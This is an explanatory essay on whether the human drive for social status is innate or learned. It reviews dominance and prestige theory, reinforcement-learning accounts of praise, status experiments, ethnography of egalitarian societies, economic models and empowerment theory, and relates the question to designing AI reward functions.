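# Is the human drive for social status innate or learned, and what does the answer mean for specifying AI reward functions?

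## What does it mean to ask whether status-seeking is innate?

Social status is the respect, deference and influence that others in a group grant a person. People work, spend money and take risks to gain it, and researchers disagree about where the motive comes from. Genes may build it in, as they do hunger. People may instead learn it from experience, because those whom others respect or fear tend to get more of the other things they want. Or genes may supply something simpler, such as pleasure at another person's approval, which develops into status-seeking once a child learns what a group is and what it admires.

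Designers of AI systems face a version of the same problem. They write the reward function, the rule that turns events into the signal a system learns from, and must choose what to reward directly and what to leave to learning. No sense organ detects other people's opinions. If genes nevertheless produce a motive to care about those opinions, then how they do so is relevant to making a learning system pursue something it must first learn to represent.

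### Status, prestige and dominance

Scholars define status more or less broadly, and their definition affects what they find. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) counts only respect, admiration and voluntary deference as status, and treats power, money and belonging as separate. *Pride, personality, and the evolutionary foundations of human social status* (Cheng, Tracy and Henrich, 2010) defines status as a person's influence over resources, conflicts and group decisions. A gang leader obeyed only out of fear has high status under the broader definition and perhaps none under the narrower one.

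*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes two routes to high rank, dominance and prestige, and much of the field uses this distinction to sort such cases. Dominance is status that a person takes through force, threat or intimidation, while prestige is status that others freely grant to someone they admire for skill, knowledge or generosity. For example, a manager has dominance when her staff obey her because she can dismiss them, and a surgeon has prestige when colleagues ask to watch him operate. People tend to fear and avoid dominant people but seek out and copy prestigious ones.

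Henrich and Gil-White trace prestige to the human habit of learning from others. A young hunter does best to copy the best hunter, but skill is hard to judge. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, give the example of hunting large, widely scattered game, where a hunter's returns depend on much besides his ability. Henrich and Gil-White's theory is that natural selection favored learners who could pick out skilled people to copy, and then learners who flattered and served those people to stay close to them. Once such deference was common, a newcomer could save time by noticing whom everyone else deferred to. Henrich and Gil-White think that humans share dominance with other primates and that prestige is probably unique to humans, though Jiménez and Mesoudi cite some evidence of prestige in other animals.

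This account of prestige mainly explains why people *give* deference, and explains less about why they want to receive it. If admirers provide food, help and political support, an intelligent person with no special desire for admiration might still learn to pursue it. Someone can therefore accept the whole account without deciding whether status-seeking is innate or learned.

A similar gap appears in the theory of dominance. *Dominance in Humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, 2022) starts from the Hawk-Dove game, a model of two animals competing for a resource. Two Doves share it, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight. If animals can switch roles, selection can favor a rule that settles the contest by some visible difference, even an arbitrary one such as who arrived first. The later arrival then yields, and the animals avoid a fight. When animals across a group yield in this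 way, a ranking forms. Those at the top get more resources, so the models predict selection for traits that help an animal compete for rank, but they do not specify which traits. A liking for rank itself would help, and so might strength, a good memory for past fights, or an ordinary appetite for food.

Researchers dispute whether dominance still wins influence among humans. Durkee and colleagues surveyed people in several large-scale societies and found that a readiness to inflict costs on others added little or nothing to a person's perceived influence, after allowing for the ability to provide benefits. Zeng and colleagues reply that the survey's wording for "social influence" already suggested prestige, and that some translations used a word for prestige outright. They also report that answers about inflicting costs and providing benefits overlapped too closely to separate statistically,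 and that a reanalysis restored a role for dominance, though a smaller one than for prestige. In groups of people who know or meet one another, ratings of dominance and prestige are nearly unrelated. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) reports a correlation of 0.01 between them in the groups it studied. Much of this defense comes from the people who developed the theory that dominance and prestige are separate routes to status. The complaint about translation is still hard to dismiss, because a question that in effect asks who has prestige will identify few people who gain influence through dominance.

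One person can still use both routes. Followers who admire a leader may also punish people on the leader's behalf, and admiration can bring wealth or office, which give control over other people's lives. The routes also can't be neatly separated by whether someone harms or helps others, because a person may hand out favors to make the threat of withdrawing them stronger. *Whither dominance?* describes how personality researchers often use "dominance" to mean assertiveness and a wish for leadership or control, so a finding about a "dominant personality" may not concern coercion.

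### Recognizing rank, wanting it and knowing its signs

People who speak of an "instinct for status" often conflate an ability, a motive and local knowledge. The ability is telling who outranks whom, and infants seem to have some of it before their first birthday. The motive is the wish to rank high oneself. Someone can have the ability without the motive. For example, a boy may know exactly who is the toughest child in the playground and want only to stay out of his way.

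The local knowledge concerns what earns rank in a given place, which may be cattle, a job title or scientific citations. People have to learn these markers, which can change within a lifetime, as they did among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a Tsimane village where good hunters were still respected, but hunting skill no longer predicted who had influence when the community met to settle a dispute, while schooling and fluent Spanish did. Respect and influence, which are both part of the definition of status, no longer depended on the same skills as the village's dealings with the outside world grew.

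People can learn such markers by watching whom others listen to and inferring what the group values. Someone who does this could learn the status system of nearly any society, whether or not their wish to climb it came from genes. The dispute is about that motive, so the variety of the markers is weak evidence that it is learned, and an infant's skill at reading rank is equally weak evidence that it is innate.

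### Reward, learned value and planning

Stating the possible answers exactly requires a little reinforcement learning theory, which describes how an agent learns what to do from reward. Suppose a child practices the violin and her mother praises her for it.

In a brain, the reward function is whatever circuitry turns events into a signal that strengthens or weakens behavior. Eating sugar when hungry produces a signal that strengthens behavior, while burning a finger produces one that weakens it. Sugar is a primary reward, meaning that it reinforces behavior without first being paired with another reward. Other things acquire learned value by predicting primary reward.

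Suppose that praise means nothing to the child at first, but that her mother always gives her a sweet just after praising her. A standard learning rule, leaving out any discount for delay, adjusts the value of praise like this:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + value of what comes next − old value)

If the sweet is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and nothing of value follows the sweet, then praise is worth 0.1 after the first occasion, 0.19 after the second and about 0.65 after the tenth. Practice comes before praise, so it gains value by the same rule. If the sweets stop, each bout of praise loses a tenth of the value that is left, until praise is worth almost nothing to her. If praise were a primary reward, it would go on reinforcing practice without the sweets.

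With planning, by contrast, the child may find practice dull but do it anyway because she wants to join the school orchestra so she can go on its summer trip. Practice is then an instrumental motive, something she wants only as a means. If the school cancels the trip, she can give up the violin immediately, without any slow unlearning.

In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, a post in his series on motivation in the brain, Steven Byrnes uses this machinery to argue that feeling admired must bring primary reward by itself. He holds that a person who wants something either has found, and still finds, that primary reward follows it within a second or so, or is consciously using it to reach some further end. People who enjoy being admired are seldom thinking about its long-term benefits, which leaves the first explanation. The weak point is the time limit, which he derives from his own view of how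 the brain assigns credit for reward. In the rule above, value passes back from each event to the one before it, so a long enough chain can connect praise to benefits that arrive much more than a second later.

### Three possible answers

One answer is that people have an innate drive for status itself. A drive is innate if genes specify the machinery that produces its reward, even if learning later adds to it. In this case, the machinery would respond to a person's standing. Cheng, Tracy and Henrich propose that pride evolved to push people toward status and to reward them for gaining it. They suggest that "authentic" pride, which goes with accomplishment and effort, serves prestige, while "hubristic" pride, which goes with arrogance, serves dominance. Their questionnaires from 191 undergraduates fitted this pairing, as did a study of college athletes whose teammates rated them for dominance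 and prestige. These results link each kind of pride to a route to status, but they can't show that genes rather than experience made the feelings rewarding, since a person who had learned to value status would also be proud of having it.

Another answer is that people learn to want status because it helps them get other things they want. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes explains that whoever leads an interaction gets to satisfy their other desires. A hungry person who leads chooses the restaurant, and a curious one chooses the topic. People who have other desires and can learn or plan don't need an innate desire to lead in order to start seeking status. On this view, the violinist values applause because it has led to sweets, attention and invitations, or because she expects it to.

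The remaining answer, which Byrnes defends, combines a simpler innate drive with learned concepts. He doubts that the brain contains a drive to lead or to be dominant, and thinks that evolutionary psychologists who propose such drives describe them in terms that no plausible brain circuit could implement. In *Social status part 2/2* he instead proposed an innate drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared. He has since made the wish for admiration part of Approval Reward, a proposed innate drive that makes others' good or bad feelings about oneself rewarding or punishing. By June 2026 he was telling readers to skip *Valence & Liking / Admiring* because so much of it was out of date, but he had grown more confident that an innate drive underlies the wish for admiration. On this answer, the violinist is pleased because her mother is pleased with her. She later wants to be a soloist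 because she has learned what a soloist is and how audiences feel about one.

These accounts predict much the same behavior in everyday life, so it helps to imagine cases where their predictions differ. Suppose that the girl's teacher beams at her in a private lesson, but nobody else's opinion of her changes and she gets no treat. A drive for the approval of others rewards her at once. A drive that responds only to her standing in the group does not, and a purely learned value of praise should fade if such moments never lead to other rewards. Suppose instead that she moves up a seat in the orchestra because another player has left, and that nobody feels any differently about her. A drive for standing should make this pleasant in itself, whereas a drive for approval should do so only if she imagines someone being impressed.

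People may also have more than one of these motives. Byrnes compares this to how people keep away from cliff edges. They know that a fall would hurt or kill them, and many also feel a dread of heights that needs no reasoning, so both mechanisms make them cautious. In other cases only one mechanism applies. People avoid playing with loaded guns because of what they have learned, and avoid large harmless spiders because of an innate reaction.

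### What "innate" means, and why universality is not enough

The word "innate" has caused enough confusion that some philosophers would like to drop it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers reviews the debate in *Innateness in Mind*. Paul Griffiths had argued that the word combines three properties: developing in the same way across many environments, belonging to every member of the species, and being an evolutionary adaptation. He argued that many traits have only one or two of these. Richard Samuels proposed that a mental trait is innate if it arises in normal development and has no psychological explanation. Critics replied that adolescent depression might be innate under this definition. Carruthers defines an innate trait as an unlearned one. He treats universality, early appearance and evolutionary usefulness as evidence for innateness, strongest in combination, rather than as its definition.

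On this reading, innate traits can appear after birth and can change with experience, though people often assume otherwise. Some arrive through maturation, as much of puberty does, so a wish for status that first appeared at age twelve could still be innate. Even a toddler's wish for status could be the product of two years of learning. People also learn to enjoy bitter tastes, although the initial dislike is innate.

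Every side in the dispute accepts that something is innate. A person who learns to want status because it brings other rewards must already have some unlearned rewards, such as food and relief from pain, and a capacity to learn, which nobody could acquire by learning. The sides disagree about whether any of the unlearned rewards concern other people's regard or one's place among them.

If people in every known society want status, the desire could be innate, or it could come from what Byrnes calls convergent learning, in which nearly everyone acquires the same habit or motive because their learning mechanisms and experiences are alike. Pain is innate, for example, but people everywhere have to learn to let a hot stone cool before they pick it up. If respected people in all societies eat better and have more allies, children everywhere could notice this and learn to want status. Byrnes rejects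 convergent learning as the explanation for the wish to be admired, citing how early the wish appears and how hard people find it to stop caring even when nothing else depends on it. Those claims need their own evidence, because they don't follow from the wish being universal.

A motive missing from some societies is unlikely to be the direct product of an innate drive, and this inference is stronger than the one from universality to innateness. If high standing brought the usual benefits in some society but hardly anyone there wanted it, that would be hard to explain under any of the three answers. If standing brought no benefits there and nobody sought it, the evidence would most favor the view that people learn to seek status from the benefits it brings.

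## Do people want status for its own sake, and in every society?

A person could want status only for the money, help and influence it brings. To show that people want it for its own sake, researchers have to show that they still want it without those benefits, which are seldom absent outside a laboratory. In the broadest collection of evidence, *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland call a motive fundamental if satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, if it drives many kinds of behavior, if it isn't a by-product of another motive, and if it appears in people of different cultures, sexes, ages and personalities.

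### Four tests of a fundamental motive

Most of the evidence on well-being is correlational. In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighborhoods, people one standard deviation higher in status within their group reported being, on average, about 0.45 standard deviations happier. When business students moved from school to jobs, their happiness rose or fell with their standing. Other researchers asked people to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder of standing in their community. In one study, the answers accounted for 9.5 percent of the variation in depressive symptoms beyond what age, gender and race explained. In another, the researcher exposed 106 people to a cold virus, and those who had placed themselves lower were more likely to develop an infection.

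Cheerful and healthy people may find it easier to win respect, but some experiments suggest that status also has effects of its own. In one set of experiments, researchers gave participants false reports of how many group members had nominated them as leader. The reports changed participants' self-esteem, even after the researchers accounted for how accepted participants felt.

The benefits of having status for well-being are still weak, indirect evidence of how much people want it, because having status and wanting it can affect well-being differently. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that people who saw their own status as high had better psychological health, while people who aspired to high status had worse. Each link remained after controlling for the other.

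Behavior is more direct evidence. In one lab study, 88 percent of participants wanted the first or second rank in their task group. People also seem to keep track of their standing. They overrate themselves on many desirable qualities, but their estimates of their own status correlated with their peers' ratings at about 0.50, as closely as the peers agreed with one another. The prospect of looking incompetent is also stressful. In an analysis of 208 studies, tasks in which others might judge the participant badly raised cortisol, a stress hormone, more than three times as much as tasks without an audience. Anderson and his coauthors put the average effect at 0.92 standard deviations, which is large.

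Some status seeking has a practical explanation. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a grander job title, but a better title may help someone get their next job. The choice was also hypothetical, so the workers gave up no raise by choosing the title.

Anderson and his coauthors mainly test whether the desire for status is a by-product of the need to belong. In every study that measured both status and social acceptance, status predicted happiness, self-esteem or depression after controlling for acceptance. People also protect their status in ways that could make them less liked. For example, students who care more about status ask their classmates for help less often, even though asking for a favor tends to make a person more liked. This behavior is good evidence against the idea that people want status only in order to belong. The statistical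 controls are weaker evidence, because questionnaires measure acceptance imperfectly and some of the effect of acceptance can be mistaken for an effect of status.

The larger gap is that controlling for acceptance rules out only one alternative explanation. People might also seek respect for the income, influence or allies it brings. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland write that even without an evolutionary argument, the rewards of high status would probably produce a widespread motive to seek it. So a motive can pass their tests for being fundamental without being innate.

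They concede that little cross-cultural research has tested whether the desire for status is universal. Their broadest evidence comes from Louis Tay and Ed Diener, who surveyed more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that feeling respected was associated with well-being in every region. However, the survey asked whether people felt treated with respect and felt proud of something. Someone can be treated with respect as an equal, so these answers don't show that people everywhere want to rank above others.

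The opponents the review cites mostly argue that the desire for status isn't basic, rather than that people lack it. Mark Leary and colleagues, and separately Kennon Sheldon, suggest that people seek status to be accepted, and several well-known lists of basic human motives leave status out. Other researchers have found that money, power and good looks do little for happiness. Anderson and his coauthors reply that none of these is the same as being respected.

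Some people also appear not to want high rank. In a few experiments, a minority chose the humbler of two roles, such as art gallery assistant rather than owner. If these people really don't care about rank, then some people desire status and others don't. Anderson and other colleagues found that people tended to choose a low rank when they thought the group expected it of them. That explains some of the choices, but it doesn't show that everyone who chose a low rank secretly wanted a high one.

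Anderson went further in a university press release, which PsyPost published as *Is it human nature to want high standing in one's social circle* (2015): "Everyone cares about status whether they're aware of it or not." The review supports the weaker claim that status matters on average in many different groups, and it allows for people to differ in how much they want it. Nobody can test the stronger claim just by asking people, because those who deny caring about status could be unaware that they do.

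### Paying for applause

If people value status for its own sake, they should be willing to give up money for it even when it brings them nothing else. In *Status as a Valued Resource*, Huberman, Loch and Önçüler tested this with a card game, first among 80 students at the University of Pennsylvania.

Students played in groups of four, and each had 30 cards. In the first stage, each player sent some cards to the experimenter, who shuffled the group's cards together and drew one. Its owner won the stage and went on alone to a lottery. For the lottery, the experimenter mixed the winner's remaining cards with enough blanks to make 30 and drew one. If it was not blank, the player won $20.

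Suppose that a player sends *x* cards and the other three send *S* between them. The chance of getting the $20 is then:

x / (x + S) × (30 − x) / 30

Sending more cards makes it easier to win the first stage but harder to win the money. If all four players cared only about money and each chose the best reply to the others, each would send about 13 cards (90/7).

For 44 of the students, the game ended there. The other 36 knew beforehand that the experimenter would announce the winner of the first stage and encourage the group to congratulate that person. They sent an average of 17.72 cards, against 16.09 in the version without congratulations, a difference statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If everyone in a group sent the average number, this reduced each player's expected winnings only slightly, from about $2.32 to about $2.05. Players sent about three cards too many even without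 congratulations, so they may also have enjoyed winning for itself or misjudged the odds.

Only the men responded to the promise of applause. Their average rose from 16.68 cards to 19.70, while the women's barely changed, from 15.31 to 15.25. The applause version had only 20 men and 16 women, so this is weak evidence for a general difference between the sexes, and the review by Anderson and his coauthors found no consistent difference. Applause may also be a poor measure of status for some people. One of the four women who won the first stage said she had been a bit embarrassed.

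The design removed the most obvious benefits of status, since congratulations brought no extra money and the players separated after the game. But they all attended the same university and might have expected to meet again. Someone who liked attention and approval but cared nothing for rank might also pay for applause. And by promising congratulations, the experimenter told players that winning the first stage was an achievement, which could make them try harder to win it.

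Huberman and his coauthors published an experiment in 2004 that covered five countries. According to Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, players in all five gave up money for applause, though the amount varied by country. The first result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one American campus, but the doubts about what applause measures apply to the other countries too.

### Wanting more respect than others get

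In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) tested whether people are content in a group where everyone is highly respected, or want more respect than those around them.

The experimenters recruited undergraduates in groups of five and analyzed answers from 226 of them. The students filled in personality questionnaires and took a test of how well they recognized emotions. Each then saw invented scores for the other members and rated everyone's status. The experimenters gave each student false results, saying that the group had rated his or her status at either 4 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and that the other members had averaged either 4 or 6. The students then answered questions about their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life.

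Students felt better when their own rating was high and when the others' ratings were low. Their own rating accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in well-being, and the others' ratings accounted for about 6 percent. Students rated 6 felt better when the others in their group were rated 4 than when the others were also rated 6, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). When everyone had the same rating, students felt about the same whether that rating was 4 or 6 (p = 0.808). Anderson and Hildreth concluded that the students cared only about their standing relative to others.

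A simpler explanation is that students wanted to lead the group in a later exercise. The experimenters had said that the ratings would decide who led, so students could expect to lead if they were rated 6 among 4s, but not if they were rated 4 among 6s. When everyone had the same rating, whether 4 or 6, each had about the same chance of leading. Wanting to lead would therefore produce the whole pattern, even if students wanted it only because the leader makes the decisions. Students also learned from the ratings how others judged their personality and skill, which could please or hurt them regardless of what it meant for their rank.

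In a second study, Anderson and Hildreth asked 715 Americans online to choose between two imaginary groups. In the first, their own status would be 5 and everyone else's would average 6. In the second, everyone else's would average 4, and their own would be a number that varied from person to person:

| Own status in the second group | Share who chose the second group |
|---|---|
| 5.00 | 75% |
| 4.50 | 64% |
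| 4.08 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 44% |
| 3.33 | 27% |

Many people were willing to accept less respect to have more than those around them. On a scale where 0 means caring only about one's own level and 1 means caring only about how it compares with others', the average was 0.52. This contradicts the laboratory finding that one's own level doesn't matter at all. Anderson and Hildreth suggest that people in the survey played down their competitiveness to look good. Even when choosing the second group would not have lowered their own level, a quarter of people still chose the group where others ranked above them.

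The survey did not try to separate status from its benefits. Participants read in the instructions that others tend to follow the wishes and suggestions of people with high status. Anyone who likes getting their own way therefore had a reason to choose high relative status, whether or not they valued it for its own sake.

### What earns respect around the world

Cross-cultural surveys provide more evidence about how people earn status than about whether they want it. *Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) reports the survey that Zeng and colleagues criticized for its wording. In it, 2,751 people in 14 countries judged how 240 traits, acts and events, such as being physically strong, doing charity work and being unreliable, would change a person's status. A separate group of 515 Americans judged what each item revealed about a person's ability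 and willingness to help or harm others.

Together, these four American judgments accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the other countries' status ratings, by the researchers' estimate. Since helpfulness counted for most of this, people in many countries apparently give status to those who seem useful to them. This pattern would help a child almost anywhere learn how to gain respect, so it fits convergent learning as well as it fits an innate drive. The survey also can't show that the raters wanted status themselves, because nobody asked them.

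Christopher von Rueden's research among the Tsimane, an Amazonian people, bears more directly on motive. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland report from his work that Tsimane men who earn more money spend a larger share of it on conspicuous leisure goods, such as watches and radios. The men may buy these goods to display their success, or simply to use them. A 2011 study by von Rueden and colleagues found that Tsimane men with more influence in the community had more children, and that fewer of their children died. Tsimane men therefore have practical reasons to seek status, whether or not they enjoy it.

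### Societies that mock the successful

Some hunter-gatherers pose a harder problem for the claim that everyone wants status, because they mock or punish anyone who claims to be superior. The anthropologist Richard Lee lived among the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert in southern Africa. His essay *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969) describes how he bought them a huge ox for a Christmas feast and then heard for days that it was old, thin and hardly worth eating. When they butchered it, it was thick with fat. The !Kung told him that they talked this way about any hunter's kill. They explained that a young man who brings home a lot of meat may start to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his inferiors, so they call his meat worthless to keep him humble.

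On one reading, such societies show that people have no innate desire to outrank others. The !Kung had no powerful chiefs and expected good hunters to be modest, so people elsewhere may learn to crave rank from living in unequal societies.

Another anthropologist, Christopher Boehm, drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he collected accounts of small societies whose members criticize, ridicule, disobey, abandon or, occasionally, kill a man who tries to dominate them. He called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy", because the ordinary members together control anyone who tries to dominate them. On his account, equality takes constant work because people are inclined to dominate others and also resent being dominated.

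Boehm's reading explains why the !Kung insult good meat, which would be pointless if successful hunters never became arrogant. When they explained the custom to Lee, they also described a hunter's ambition as a familiar danger. But a group might need such customs even if only a few members wanted to dominate, just as a town needs locks when only a few residents steal. So the customs are good evidence that some people in these societies want superiority, but weak evidence that everyone does. People can also resent bullies without wanting rank themselves, because they lose food and freedom when someone bosses them around.

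Ridicule can restrain a hunter only if he cares what others think of him, or fears what they might do next. If he cares for its own sake, then people want others' good opinion even in societies that forbid them to claim superiority. It would help to know whether !Kung hunters privately enjoyed praise, and whether people from such societies sought superiority once they lived where nobody punished it.

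The case for a universal desire to outrank others is thus weaker than the case for a widespread desire to be respected. Many people also seem to value respect for more than its immediate benefits. The best evidence is the card game, in which players paid for congratulations that brought them no money. But those players had spent about twenty years in a world where respect usually leads to other good things. They could have learned to value respect there and continued to value it when it brought them nothing else, or they could have been born with a drive that makes it rewarding.

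## Could status-seeking be learned from the benefits that status brings?

Babies depend on other people for nearly everything, and pleased people tend to give more than annoyed ones. A child born indifferent to others' opinions would therefore have thousands of chances to learn that those opinions affect what she gets. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have each used this fact to explain status-seeking without an innate drive for status, though they disagree about what the child learns and which rewards she learns it from.

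### Praise as a learned reward

Psychologists call something with learned value a "conditioned reinforcer". The behaviorist B. F. Skinner, in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), used the idea to explain why people want attention, approval and the submission of others. Many conditioned reinforcers depend on a single need. For example, a bell that announces food has little effect on an animal that has just eaten. But approval leads to food, comfort, help and money, so a person nearly always lacks something it has brought in the past. Skinner called such reinforcers "generalized" and thought they could stay effective after the rewards behind them had stopped, so that people come to want approval for its own sake.

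*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* describes how this learning could begin in infancy or even before birth. A pregnant woman's stress hormones and blood pressure change with her emotions, and these changes affect the fetus. After the birth, a contented parent provides food, warmth and gentle touch, while an upset parent may shout. Infants start learning early which events go together, so they could come to value a parent's good mood just as they come to value chocolate after tasting it. On this account, a person can value approval for its own sake without having inherited that value.

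The paper also explains why approval is worth learning from. Being scolded is less harmful than eating a poisonous mushroom, and a farmer can frown at a child's bad planting months before the crop fails. But if approval is so useful for learning, there would have been selection pressure to make it innately rewarding. The paper accepts that approval could spread norms whether its appeal is innate or learned.

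### What should happen when the treats stop

Suppose the young violinist's mother follows her praise with a sweet half the time, at random. If the girl values the sweet at 1 and praise starts at 0, the learning rule given earlier moves the value of praise toward 0.5, the average reward that follows it. Then the sweets stop for good. At a learning rate of 0.1, praise loses a tenth of its remaining value each time the mother gives it, so after 20 more times its value is 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.06.

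Now suppose that praise also carries a primary reward of 0.2. Its value nears 0.7 while the sweets last. When they stop, it falls toward 0.2 and settles there:

| Bouts of praise since the last sweet | Purely learned value | Learned value plus a primary reward of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Praise loses appeal whether its value was purely learned or partly innate, so a drop doesn't show that the value was purely learned. Some appeal may also remain without any of it being innate, because a learned value fades gradually. If a sweet had always followed praise, a purely learned value would have started at 1 and would still be about 0.25 after 13 bouts without a sweet. The two cases can be distinguished by whether the value levels off above zero after a long run without benefits.

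The applause experiment was very short by this standard. Its players expected only one round of congratulations that brought no benefits, so a purely learned value would hardly have begun to fall.

Nobody could run the long version of the experiment on a child, because she would have to grow up among people who admired her but never treated her any better for it. Researchers could applaud adults in a laboratory for weeks without giving them any benefit, but the adults might learn only that applause is useless there, because it would still bring them benefits elsewhere.

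Those benefits are also irregular, which makes it hard to notice when they have ended. If a sweet follows praise half the time, five bouts in a row without one will happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time, so the girl soon has reason to suspect a change. If some benefit follows one time in twenty, 45 bouts in a row without any will happen by chance about 10 percent of the time. Animals and people generally persist longer at a behavior that has brought rewards irregularly than at one that has always brought them. The simple learning rule leaves this out, since it shrinks the value by the same fraction whatever the earlier pattern of rewards.

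Behavior can also mislead an experimenter about what someone values. The girl might keep practicing out of habit after praise has stopped pleasing her. Or she might seek her teacher's praise without enjoying it, because she will need a reference for music school. An experimenter who only counted her hours of practice would mistake either case for a lasting love of praise.

### How people might learn to enjoy approval

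Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, explains in more detail how a learned behavior could become enjoyable in itself. Heyes, a psychologist, thinks people inherit general abilities to learn and acquire much of their more specialized thinking from their culture. She writes about why people follow social norms, but the researchers she disagrees with use kinds of evidence that also appear in the dispute about status. They point out that norms are universal and important, that children follow them early, and that people comply even when they have nothing to gain.

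Heyes gives the example of a Victorian child who learns to stand when an adult enters the room. At first the child stands because adults respond with smiles and attention. With repetition, standing may become a habit. The child may also come to enjoy standing for its own sake, because the feeling of rising from a chair in that setting has so often come just before a smile. No gene specifies a reward for standing. The feeling of being looked up to could become enjoyable in the same way. However, this learned pleasure should fade if the smiles stop for long enough, though they presumably continued in a Victorian household.

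She also argues that early behavior suggests an innate mechanism only if the child's surroundings contained too little information for the child to have learned the behavior. Linguists call this a "poverty of the stimulus" argument, after Noam Chomsky's claim that children know more grammar than they could have picked up from what they hear. So researchers who find a two-year-old seeking admiration would also need to know how often admiration had already brought that child attention, food or help.

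In several brain-scan studies that Heyes reviews, people rated faces or music and then heard whether others agreed with them. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, as food and money do. Heyes takes this as evidence that general-purpose learning handles social information. The activation doesn't show whether agreement was rewarding from birth, because money activates the same system and nobody is born wanting money.

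Heyes also doubts some laboratory evidence for innate social motives. In economic games, people will pay to punish a cheat who hasn't harmed them, but Western adults seldom do this in everyday life when nobody is watching. One explanation she cites is that players want to please or impress the experimenters. That may be right, but it replaces one social motive with another, the desire for other people's good opinion, which is the motive in dispute here.

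### Rank as a means to other goods

Economists have modeled people who compete hard for rank but get no pleasure from rank itself. Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1992), in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, treat status as a ranking that determines how well people do at getting things that markets don't allocate. Examples in their 1991 working paper include an attractive spouse, a good place in church, a respectful audience and the cemetery plot with the best view.

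The simplest version of their model concerns fathers who start with equal wealth and decide how much to save for their sons. The women whom the sons might marry differ in some desirable quality that nobody can buy or sell. A woman with several offers accepts the richest man, so the richest son marries the most desirable woman, the next richest marries the next most desirable, and so on. Each father tries to maximize:

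satisfaction from consumption now + β × (satisfaction from his son's consumption + quality of his son's wife)

Here β is the weight he gives to the next generation. The fathers begin as equals and can copy one another, so in equilibrium they must all be equally satisfied. A father whose son marries better therefore loses as much satisfaction from consumption as he gains from the marriage. Suppose that satisfaction from consumption is the natural logarithm of consumption, that β is 1 and that the women's quality ranges from 0 to 1. The father whose son marries the woman at the bottom saves half his output, as he would if wealth had no effect on marriage. A father saves about 81 percent if his son marries the woman in the middle and about 90 percent if his son marries the woman at the top.

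These families care only about consumption and marriage, though an observer might conclude that they love being richer than their neighbors. Cole and his coauthors also describe a society in which sons inherit their rank, but a son loses it if his parents marry against custom. Families there have less reason to save, because wealth doesn't get them a better match. People in two societies could therefore have the same desires and still differ greatly in how hard they work to get rich.

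The model shows that status-seeking can arise without a taste for status, but it was not meant to show that people lack one. In *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*, Postlewaite (1997) calls the evolutionary case for some inborn concern with rank "compelling" and thinks humans could have kept a desire to rise even where it no longer helps them. He leaves this concern out of his models mainly because an economist who is free to add desires can explain any behavior. He would sometimes leave it out even if people did care about rank directly.

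The fathers in the model also seek wealth out of calculation, not because experience has taught them to like it. If higher rank stopped leading to better marriages, they should stop competing for it immediately, whereas someone who had learned to like rank would lose interest gradually. If real people keep seeking status after it stops bringing such benefits, their behavior needs another explanation.

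### Status as control over the future

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell traces status-seeking to a single general drive for empowerment. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel through which an agent acts on the world, measured in bits of information. Cannell prefers to measure how much an agent's actions can influence the future state of the world. If every action has a predictable result, this measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

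For example, a man who can bring about four different outcomes by himself has 2 bits of empowerment. If two other people start deferring to him, and each will do either of two things at his request, he can bring about 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 outcomes, which is 4 bits. Cannell argues that much of anyone's control over the future depends on other people, so a learner that seeks control will come to seek status. In his view, children soon discover that what their parents think affects what they are allowed to do, and they try to influence those thoughts much as they earlier learned to control their limbs.

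Cannell therefore treats the wish for status as learned and the wish for control as innate. He lists artificial agents that have learned to walk, open doors, use keys and escape from predators using rewards that approximate empowerment. These results show that one general reward can produce a wide range of sensible behavior, but not that the human brain computes such a reward or that an agent with one would come to enjoy admiration.

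Steven Byrnes, who defends an innate drive, objects that nobody can tell what will be empowering without knowing the future. Lock picks help someone who gets locked out but harm someone the police search, and a newborn knows nothing about its future. Cannell replies that a learner needs only to estimate its control from what it knows so far. This reply makes the theory easier to test, because if status-seeking comes from empowerment alone, children should want admiration only after they have some evidence that it gives them control.

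The theory also doesn't easily explain why people want admiration when it can give them no control. Cannell writes that an agent about to die has almost no empowerment, yet many dying people care how others will remember them. He could answer that they learned to like admiration because it was useful throughout their lives. That is Skinner's explanation again, and Cannell would also have to explain why the liking doesn't fade.

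### Byrnes's case against a purely learned motive

In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes rejects convergent learning as the source of the wish to be admired. He says the wish appears early, persists, arises reliably, and varies widely in strength between people. He also offers a tentative argument from the behavior of some sociopaths. He states most of these reasons briefly and without data.

Early appearance is weak evidence that status-seeking is innate unless we know how early it appears. Under the learning rule above, a learned value reaches 88 percent of its final level after 20 pairings, which a baby's parents could provide in a few days. The learning rate is invented, but even a rate ten times lower would require only about 210 pairings. Learning could therefore readily explain a wish for approval at age two, but a wish for approval in the first days of life would be hard to explain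 that way.

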